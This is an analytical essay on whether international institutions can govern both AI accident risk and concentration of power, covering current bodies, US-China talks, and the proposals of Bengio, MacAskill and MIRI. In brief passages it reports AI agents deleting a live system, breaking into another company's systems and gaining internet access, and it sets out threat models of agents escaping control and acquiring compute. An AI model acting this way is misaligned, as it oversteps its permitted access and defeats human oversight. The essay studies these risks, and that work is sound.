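# Can International Institutions Govern Both AI Accident Risk and Power Concentration?

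## The two dangers and the international bodies that exist today

States have begun to negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI), as they do over other technologies whose effects cross borders. Two dangers of the most advanced systems come up throughout these talks. The first is that people may lose control of the systems. The second is that the systems may work as their makers intend, but give one state, company or small group so much power that others can no longer check it. Intergovernmental bodies (organisations that states set up by agreement, with members, rules and usually their own staff) are a proposed remedy for both. But steps that reduce the first danger often increase the second.

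### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and that those people can no longer correct or stop them. An incident can meet the first condition without the second. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself) received a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Nobody intended this, but the outage ended and people remained in charge.

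*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might notice that an AI system has slipped from human control. It describes two ways this could happen. In the first, an agent escapes its developer's computers and acquires money or compute (chips and processing capacity) for itself. As of June 2026, when the paper was written, AI systems had not fully shown the abilities this would take. In the second, an institution legitimately installs an agent, which then pursues its task beyond the limits its operators meant to set. This requires only abilities that AI already has. The operators contribute too, because once an agent proves useful, they check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. Bollinger and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed a real case of loss of control, so their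 methods for detecting one remain untried.

Deliberate misuse differs from loss of control because the user wants the harm and the system does as it is told, as when a criminal gets a model to write malicious code. Measures against misuse therefore target users, for instance by checking who they are or refusing certain requests, while measures against loss of control target the system and its developer, through tests before release, secure containment and a reliable way to shut the system down. The two problems can overlap, since an attacker could release an agent that goes further than planned. Accident risk is the wider term for serious harm from AI that nobody intended. Loss of control is the part of it that matters most for international agreements, because the damage might be irreversible and might spread to other countries.

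OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had two relevant incidents in 2026. During the summer, AI agents in one of its tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Aguirre (2026) recalls this incident in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the pause. Containment failed in this second incident, but OpenAI could still halt its own work, so the incident was a warning rather than a full loss of control. OpenAI made the decision to pause itself, and no international body had the power to order it.

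### Concentration of power

Concentration of power means that one state, company or small group gains so much power through AI that others can no longer check it. It takes three forms that work differently.

A state may gain power over other states if AI gives it a lasting lead in weapons, cyber capabilities and economic growth, because other governments would lose the means to resist its demands. A company may gain power over governments and publics if public services and armed forces come to depend on its models and have no substitute, or if only its own staff understand what the models can do. A small group may also gain power within a state. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove that check.

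A remedy for one form of power concentration can fail to prevent another. Suppose ten governments shared control of the strongest AI equally. None could dominate the other nine, but each could still use its share against its own population.

Better technical control does not help against power concentration either. A system that obeys its owner perfectly poses no risk of loss of control, but that obedience also makes it very useful to an owner who wants to dominate others.

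As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. The best model with downloadable weights is Chinese. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put it about three months behind the leaders. Such a short gap counts against the idea that any single firm already has a lasting monopoly, but only a few countries have companies making models this strong. Bollinger and colleagues also observe that a small number of cloud providers handle most of the computing that frontier models do when they reason through a task.

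The United States also has some influence over how fast China, the other leading country, advances. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers may import under licence from the American firm Nvidia is the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

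### Why the remedies conflict

A short calculation shows why people who fear accidents want few developers. Suppose that n developers each build a very capable system, and that each has the same chance p of a catastrophic accident. One developer avoids an accident with chance 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent of one another, all n developers avoid one with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

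1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer's risk p is 2%, the total risk is 2% for one developer, about 6% for three, about 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. Ten developers could match the 2% total of a single developer only if each cut its own risk to about 0.2%. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured p, but each extra developer adds risk whatever the value of p.

Governments can keep the number of AI developers (n) low by licensing them, restricting chip sales or merging rival projects into one. Whoever grants the licences or runs the merged project then decides who may have the most powerful technology of the time. Remedies for concentrated power spread chips, skills and model weights among more countries and companies, which raises n, and nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them.

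The sum leaves out several things, and some of them change the answer.

The formula treats p, each developer's risk, as fixed, but developers racing against rivals may shorten their tests for fear of losing. If competition doubled each developer's risk to 4%, the combined risk from ten developers would be about 34% instead of 18%. Racing therefore strengthens the case for fewer developers.

Adding developers raises the total risk less when their failures have shared causes. Developers use similar training methods, hire from the same pool of people and read the same research. If a flaw common to all of them were the only source of danger, and had a 2% chance of proving fatal, the total risk would be 2% whether there were one developer or ten. When the causes are partly shared, the total risk for ten developers lies between 2% and the roughly 18% that would result if each had an independent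 2% risk.

A sole developer's p might not be 2% either. It might be lower, because nobody is racing and all the safety researchers work in one place. It might also be higher, because no competitor can find the developer's mistakes or show that a safer method works.

The largest omission is the sole developer's power. Let q be the chance that whoever controls the only project abuses that power in a way others cannot undo, and assume for simplicity that ten competing developers keep one another completely in check. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.98 × (1 − q) with one developer and 0.98^10 with ten. The two are equal when q is about 17%, so if both disasters are equally bad, a monopoly is safer only when q is below that figure. The assumption about the ten rivals favors them, because one might still pull ahead and dominate. Much of the disagreement about international control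 of AI is in effect a disagreement about q and whether good institutions could lower it.

Some measures avoid the conflict, such as a duty to report serious incidents or a common method for testing models. These shut no one out and give a supervisor little power. Most of what international bodies do about AI today is of this kind.

### The bodies that exist today

Five arrangements matter most, and none of them can order a developer to stop training a model.

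The newest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Twelve Asian and ten African countries signed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and so did Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. At least 34 countries have therefore signed, but the United States has not.

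Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) summarises WAICO's stated aim as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. WAICO's practical tasks, as listed by the magazine India's World, are narrower: capacity-building, technical standards, interoperability (making systems from different makers work together), open-source software and coordination with the United Nations. The list does not include licences, inspections or penalties. The work mainly concerns inequality between states, the first form of concentrated power, and relates only indirectly to accidents.

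WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and may admit observers, and a Secretariat that carries those decisions out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) notes that the agreement provides for no other organs, but raises the possibility that WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles without a further treaty, and that these might feed into the UN's work. Even then, the rules would bind only members, and of the two countries with the leading developers, only China is a member.

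The United Nations has two new arrangements of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting open to all UN member states, and companies, academics and civil society groups also attend. Both grew out of *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, according to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. (Their own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had urged the UN to create such a panel.)

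The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, in Geneva, where the panel published its preliminary report. Hickok and colleagues summarise the report as covering violations of human rights, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, so it goes well beyond accidents. Secretary-General António Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build their skills.

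The panel can publish findings and the Dialogue can discuss them, but neither can bind a state, let alone a company. The UN Security Council could in principle impose binding measures, but the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models, can each veto them.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the government offices that test advanced models, is the body closest to the technical side of accident risk. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The institutes compare testing methods, run joint exercises and share what they learn. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.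 The network has no treaty behind it, so it is hardly an intergovernmental body in the strict sense. It has no authority over companies, and the British and American institutes began their work on models that developers voluntarily gave them access to. That access is still valuable because much of the best evidence about a misbehaving system is in private company records. Bollinger and colleagues want outside monitors to work with the institutes for that reason.

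Of the five, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty with legal duties about how AI is built and used. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature by European and non-European states in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed at the start. China took no part in the negotiations. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, states that ratify must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights and take account of democratic values. GPPi adds that the negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus.

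Those trade-offs led to broad exemptions. The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that a company is still training therefore falls largely outside the treaty, although people worried about loss of control most want supervision at that stage. Each state must consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, but the decision is its own.

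### What leaders said at the United Nations in September 2026

AI dominated the opening of the General Assembly. On Monday 21 September the scientific panel, mindful of the recent Hugging Face break-in, warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. In a farewell address the next day, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls. Donald Trump, the US president, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

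According to Aguirre's account of the week, three company heads spoke to the Security Council on Wednesday: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but thought they were short on practical measures, and called for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself.

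That week's demands focused much more on controlling machines than on the people who own them. Guterres had addressed the danger of concentrated power two months earlier, at a conference in Shanghai. Xinhua quotes him as saying there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

### Where the US and Chinese governments stand

The US government will talk to China about AI risks but will not accept a global authority. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their next meeting, in Washington in September, they named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers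 use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.) Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, immediately said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had made public who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such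 a channel could give early warning of an accident, but it would not oblige either side to stop the work that caused it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He repeated his opposition to strong regulation the same day. Bessent described a firmer result to CNBC, saying the two presidents had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. AsiaOne reports that in the same interview he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This view treats one country's advantage as a safety measure, and Chinese officials are unlikely to share it.

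The Chinese government wants the United Nations at the centre of a fair system of global AI governance, and is also willing to keep talking to the United States. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, stated this position on 28 September (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In November the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about it, Guo's colleague Mao Ning said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that no one should form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

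Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States, which leads in models and chips, resists a body that might limit it, while China, in second place, favours forums in which every state has a seat. Neither has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its developers' laboratories. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and a tariff truce still to settle.

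## The case for a jointly controlled AI project

Supporters of joint control want to limit the number of developers without leaving the strongest AI to one government or firm. Several states would own or supervise the work together, and each would have some means of stopping the others from abusing it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a network of public-interest laboratories in several democracies. The philosopher William MacAskill has instead proposed a single large project that the United States would lead and its allies could check.

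### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the technique behind today's AI. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) assumes that regulation will fail somewhere because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will cut corners, and criminals will ignore the law. Humanity would then need a "Plan B" against rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended the harm. Bengio proposes building defensive AI that is more capable than the rogue systems and can help people counter their cyberattacks, manipulation or biological weapons.

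Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would do this work. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their computing power and funds. The laboratories would share progress with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else, because published defences are easier to get around. If they found safe and useful applications, such as in medicine, they would pass them on to universities and companies.

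The core of the case for joint control is that having several laboratories avoids a single point of failure, which guards against both loss of control and concentration of power. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, the rogue system would face several others of similar strength. If one of the democracies turned authoritarian, the remaining members would have enough AI power to balance it.

The earlier calculation treated every accident as a catastrophe, but in Bengio's network an accident becomes a catastrophe only if the other laboratories fail to contain it. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. To be as safe as a single laboratory with a 2% risk and no one to contain its failure, the network would have to contain about 79% of such accidents.

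Nobody knows whether defending AIs could stop a rogue one. Attack may be easier than defence, so an AI as capable as the rogue one might still be unable to stop a disease that was already spreading. Sharing research keeps the defenders strong, but it also means that if a flawed training method made one laboratory's system go rogue, the others might have used the same method.

Bengio would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. Investors would push a commercial laboratory to expand its market share, and a government might want an advantage over other countries or over its opponents at home. Either pressure could start an arms race in which safety came second. He therefore wants democracies to negotiate the funding together, so that no single funder can impose such aims. The ban would still be hard to police, because the laboratories would work closely with member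 countries' national security agencies, and an AI that can defeat advanced cyberattacks can probably carry them out too. The umbrella organisation would need the power to inspect how members used the technology, and would need oversight itself.

Bengio acknowledged that if licences and limits on open release leave only a few laboratories working on the most dangerous systems, those who control them "may wield dangerously excessive power". He therefore considers the laboratories' mission and governance part of the safety plan.

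He also had a safety reason for starting with democracies. He expects dictators to make worse decisions about dangerous AI because they hear few objections and care most about keeping power. The umbrella organisation would still coordinate with a body that set safety standards for everyone and represented all countries, including undemocratic ones. A link to the United Nations would help keep a few rich countries from gaining power at the expense of poorer ones.

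### How Bengio's position changed

The 2023 article focused on deliberate misuse and loss of control, and discussed concentrated power mostly as something a good remedy must avoid. Bengio (2025) gave it the same weight as the other dangers in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, an essay published that December. He distinguished three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Simply spreading the technology would therefore not satisfy him, because it would help the weak actors who might cause chaos.

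His remedy also became broader. In 2023 he proposed that the laboratories build defences while companies kept developing AI under regulation. In 2025 he wanted the world to manage transformative AI as a global public good. To economists, a public good is something, such as clean air, that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Owners can easily restrict access to an AI model, so Bengio's phrase describes how he thinks states should treat the technology. Protection from a rogue AI is closer to the economists' meaning, because everyone would benefit, including countries that had paid nothing. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises a talk in which he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, should not be left solely to markets or geopolitical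 rivalry. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors financial risks, Bengio called for AI safety treaties, backed by software and hardware to verify compliance.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, of 23 September 2026, Bengio also called for states to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy, and carry liability insurance. He named power concentration as a global threat and said that decisions affecting everyone "should be made by us all". But he did not say which body should grant the licences. In 2023 he had described power concentration as a side effect of licensing, and by that reasoning, how much power licensing concentrates depends on who grants the licences.

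Bengio has urged middle powers, countries less powerful than the United States or China, to develop AI together. In *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*, Hemmadi (2025) reports that Bengio thinks Canada is too small to have influence alone and that it would be a "huge mistake" to think middle powers can no longer catch up. A University of Oxford page on a proposed multinational AI project similarly argues that mid-sized economies acting together could be a strong third voice.

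Public, multinational funding now exists on a small scale. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. That is about US$216 million, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). LawZero can provide evidence that states are willing to pay jointly for safety research, but because it is a single laboratory, it cannot test whether several laboratories would keep one another in check.

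### Why the first AGI project might become a world government

MacAskill works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He proposes a joint project to build AGI. Part of the reason for sharing control of it comes from Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, with the power of one even though nobody had set it up for that purpose.

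The argument first assumes that developers can make an AI follow a chosen set of principles. Someone must choose those principles and decide the cases they do not cover. Unless the founders arrange otherwise, the governing board will do both, and so will control how the project's AGI and later systems behave.

The next assumption is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other states and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project might give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but nobody could force it to.

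Forethought considers this outcome uncertain. AI progress might hit bottlenecks, or competitors might catch up before the leader could use its advantage. Rivals are now only months behind, so the explosion would have to produce a decisive gain very quickly, or the leader would have to widen the gap first. But Forethought argues that nobody can yet rule out an explosion that is fast, long and confined to one project.

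A private company is the type of developer least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A national project has no government above it, although other countries could threaten war or cut off chip-making equipment to get a share. A coalition is even harder to resist because it has more military strength, may include the whole chip supply chain, and leaves fewer strong countries outside.

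Joint control makes it less likely that one member will dominate the others, but more likely that the members together could dominate everyone else. Forethought accepts this tradeoff because several governments with real control could oppose one that turned authoritarian. It concludes that the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer a project that is led by governments, shared by several democracies, and governed by temporary rules, and that gives outside countries benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. It describes these conclusions as "weakly held" and leaves aside other considerations that might outweigh them.

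### How "Intelsat for AGI" would work

MacAskill's design appeared in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. His two main goals are a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, and checks that would stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking them.

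The United States must also be willing to join, so Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the Americans run the project day to day.

A small group of democracies would first agree on a common position to strengthen their bargaining position, then negotiate with the United States. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and companies could join later by buying a share of ownership and accepting the rules. MacAskill would encourage China to join later, but presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese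 membership more likely.

Members would invest in the project and ban frontier training outside it. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix is less strict than his summary. It allows a member to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) if the project approves and can verify that the model is not becoming able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree, since that ability would drive an intelligence explosion. The project could change the threshold as methods improve. The project would therefore have a conflict of interest, because it would build AI itself while deciding what its members' own developers could build.

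One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the models under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. On current trends, MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, more than 4,000 times what Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero.

He admits that this spending would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks that is acceptable if the developers gain enough of a lead to stop and start when they need to. But much larger training runs could also produce abilities that nobody has had time to study, and a lead makes the work safer only if those in charge use it to slow down. Having only one developer would not help much if its larger runs were far riskier.

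### The countries left outside

A country that stayed out could still be in "good standing" if it trained nothing above the threshold without permission and did not attack members. It would receive restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes these terms would give outsiders a reason to accept minimum safety standards.

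The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the likely alternative is that one country makes all the decisions. The 10% of equity that he reserves for countries in good standing would do little to correct the imbalance. Half would be split equally among those countries and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18% of humanity, would receive about 0.9% of the equity, compared with 52% for the United States.

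Forethought defends a democratic club partly by counting the people whose views it would represent. Going from one dictator to 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from a coalition of several hundred million to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. Most of the gain in moral diversity therefore comes from avoiding autocracy. The count is a sensible measure of how many points of view reach the board, but a board that hears many views can still make bargains at the expense of people who have no vote.

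Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. Answers to such a general question are weak evidence of how governments would vote on AI, and 31% is a large minority for a group whose purpose is to prevent dictatorship.

China is the harder problem for safety. To be in good standing, it would have to give up independent frontier training and trust promises from a project in which its main rival held most of the equity. If it refused, there would be at least two developers. If each carried the illustrative 2% risk, the total would be about 4%, or about 8% if racing doubled each developer's risk. MacAskill lists racing and conflict as drawbacks of a project without China.

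Exclusion could also provoke an attack. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an online essay, points out that states may recognise a decisive AI only after it exists, which gives rivals a reason to act early, possibly even with nuclear weapons. It therefore favours a shared programme under multilateral oversight that states can verify. This argument supports joint control, but a project that excludes the second most advanced AI power would not fully address the risk of attack.

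### Whether the host could seize the data centres

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where electricity is cheap and building is easier, and half in other founding countries. MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the data centres once AGI existed, so he proposes two safeguards. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if that proves technically feasible, and distribute them in parts among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of six of the nine.

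Cryptography can enforce a six-of-nine rule. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to hide a secret key in a curve. For this project, the curve would be a polynomial of degree five, which takes six points to determine, and the key would be its height at zero. Each of the nine founders would receive one point. Any six could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five could not, because for every possible key there is a curve of this type that passes through their five points.

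This arrangement gives the allies a strong position. The United States would have one part of the key and need five more to unlock the models. The other eight founders would have more parts than they needed, along with half of the computing power. If the United States seized its half of the computing power, the allies could in principle still unlock the models and run them without its consent, so a seizure might gain it very little.

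The weakness is that chips must decrypt the weights to use them. An AGI running in an American data centre would therefore have its decrypted weights in a building the United States physically controlled. Secure chips can make those weights hard to copy, but a government that holds the hardware, and whose own companies designed it, would be exceptionally well placed to defeat those protections. The United States would also have the contractors' engineers, who could train a similar model.

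Kill switches have a similar problem. American forces might cut the link to foreign capitals before seizing the data centres. The data centres could be designed to shut down whenever they lost contact, but then an ordinary network fault would also stop them. If any one founder could trigger the shutdown alone, that government, or a thief with its codes, could blackmail the project, but if several had to agree, they might act too late.

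After a successful seizure, the allies would have few good options. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what recourse exists when a party with unilateral control of AI development breaks an agreement. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, for instance, but chips already in American data centres would keep running. The split weights and switches would make betrayal slower and more visible, which might deter it, but the allies would still depend on American good faith, which some of them already doubt. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers privately fear the United States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

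Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI with one or more corporations that have shareholders around the world, stronger corporate governance and a lower risk of expropriation. People in many countries could then share in the profits without waiting for a treaty. But foreign shareholders would rely on the host country to respect their property, much as the founders in MacAskill's proposal would rely on it to respect the project. Forethought adds that corporate governance is untested as a check on political power, and that once a company had AGI, its chief executive might outwit or ignore the board.

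### Who would hold the votes

In MacAskill's plan, votes depend on equity. The United States would have 52%, the eight other founders would share 15%, and countries in good standing would have 10%. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could buy shares too, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as the principles the AI follows, its deployment and the release of its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the support of at least five other founders, and any four founders could block it. The United States could also block the others, since they could never have more than 48% of the votes.

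Shares that carry no vote increase the weight of all the others. If companies bought c of the 23 percentage points and countries bought the rest, the American share of the votes would be

52 / (100 − c)

| Points bought by companies | Points bought by countries | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 52.0% |
| 11.5 | 11.5 | 58.8% |
| 22 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 23 | 0 | 67.5% |

If companies bought all 23 points, the United States would have 52 of the 77 points that carried votes, or 67.5%. That is just over two thirds, so only the founders' rule would stop it from deciding everything alone. Other countries could bring its share below two thirds by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points. But none of these points would have been sold at the start, so if unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would begin with 67.5%.

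The American share might be even larger, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members in good standing. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing gave them profits but no votes, and companies bought all 23 points, the United States would have 52 of 67 voting points, or about 78%. Countries would have to buy more than 11 of those 23 points to bring the American share below two thirds.

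MacAskill's summary includes the founders' rule, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share. The draft also omits the kill switches and the split weights. As written, it would let a United States with 67.5% of the votes choose the contractor, deploy a model, refuse new members, declare that China was not in good standing and amend the treaty. The other founders would be investors in an American project that they had no power to stop. The founders' rule may have been left out of this rough draft by oversight, and one extra sentence would restore it.

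The treaty's list of major decisions omits some that matter for accidents, including the size and timing of training runs and changes to the 10^27 threshold. A responsible scaling policy, which ties more capable AI to stronger safety measures, would need two thirds of the votes and might limit how fast the project moved. Within any such limits, the United States alone could decide whether to slow down.

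Each country's voting power would also be hard to change later. Forethought wants it fixed because after AGI a country might rapidly create huge numbers of digital citizens to gain votes. Forethought acknowledges that fixed voting power can become unfair as real populations change, so the treaty would be temporary, with new arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But if AGI brings the power that the world government argument predicts, a country that dominated the project in those five years might have little reason to negotiate a fairer deal.

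### Whether the United States would join, and MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill gives American leaders several reasons to share control. Allies would help pay for the project, supply talented researchers and guarantee access to chips and chip-making equipment. American researchers might also be more willing to work under strict security if no single government owned the result. Allies could also apply pressure by withholding equipment, closing their markets to American AI or starting a rival project. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or war.

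Such threats are far from how allies treat the United States today. MacAskill expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power to whoever builds it first. He thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they are more likely to see AI as roughly as important as electricity or the internet. Trump's rejection of global AI governance in September 2026 leaves little room for the plan for now. MacAskill works out the details because political opinion could change suddenly, and leaders in a hurry would need a design.

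He calls his support for the idea tentative, says that many of the specifics are surely wrong and does not currently plan to continue the research. He thinks a joint project would limit any single country more than a purely American one would, but its bureaucracy could be slower or less competent, and more participants could make secrets harder to protect. It would be easier to achieve than a project led by the United Nations and would avoid deadlock in the Security Council, but it would be less legitimate.

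MacAskill's main hesitations are that such a body would be highly unusual, might make worse decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The last doubt is central because a single project is the safer choice only if the chance of irreversible abuse is low. Joint control is meant to reduce that chance, but in his plan much of the reduction depends on the founders' rule and on safeguards that the host country might be able to defeat.

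## The case for a treaty that halts the most dangerous AI

MacAskill's joint project would have to stop the country that hosts it from seizing its AI. A treaty that banned the most dangerous systems would avoid this problem, because there would be no such system to seize. If nobody builds one, the number of developers n in the earlier formula is zero, so the risk of an accident is also zero, whatever the value of p. No state, company or treaty body could use such a system to dominate others either, because none of them would have one. Supporters can therefore argue that a halt reduces both dangers, while licences and joint projects reduce one but somewhat increase the other.

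### MIRI's comparison of four futures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has worked out the idea in detail. Its researchers argue that nobody knows how to give a modern AI a chosen goal, and that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably wipe out humanity. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares four options for governments. They could continue to regulate lightly. The United States could race to build advanced AI in a national project and take control of AI development worldwide. Rival countries could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Or governments could build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and technical means to stop frontier work everywhere) and at some point use it.

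MIRI rates the risks of each course. "Lock-in" here means that the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

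These are MIRI's judgments rather than measurements. It rates a halt best at reducing the risks of loss of control and war, but no better than light regulation at reducing the risk of lock-in, which is the risk closest to concentrated power. So even MIRI does not think a halt removes the danger of concentrated power.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce it, so the draft limits training to amounts well below any they think might be dangerous.

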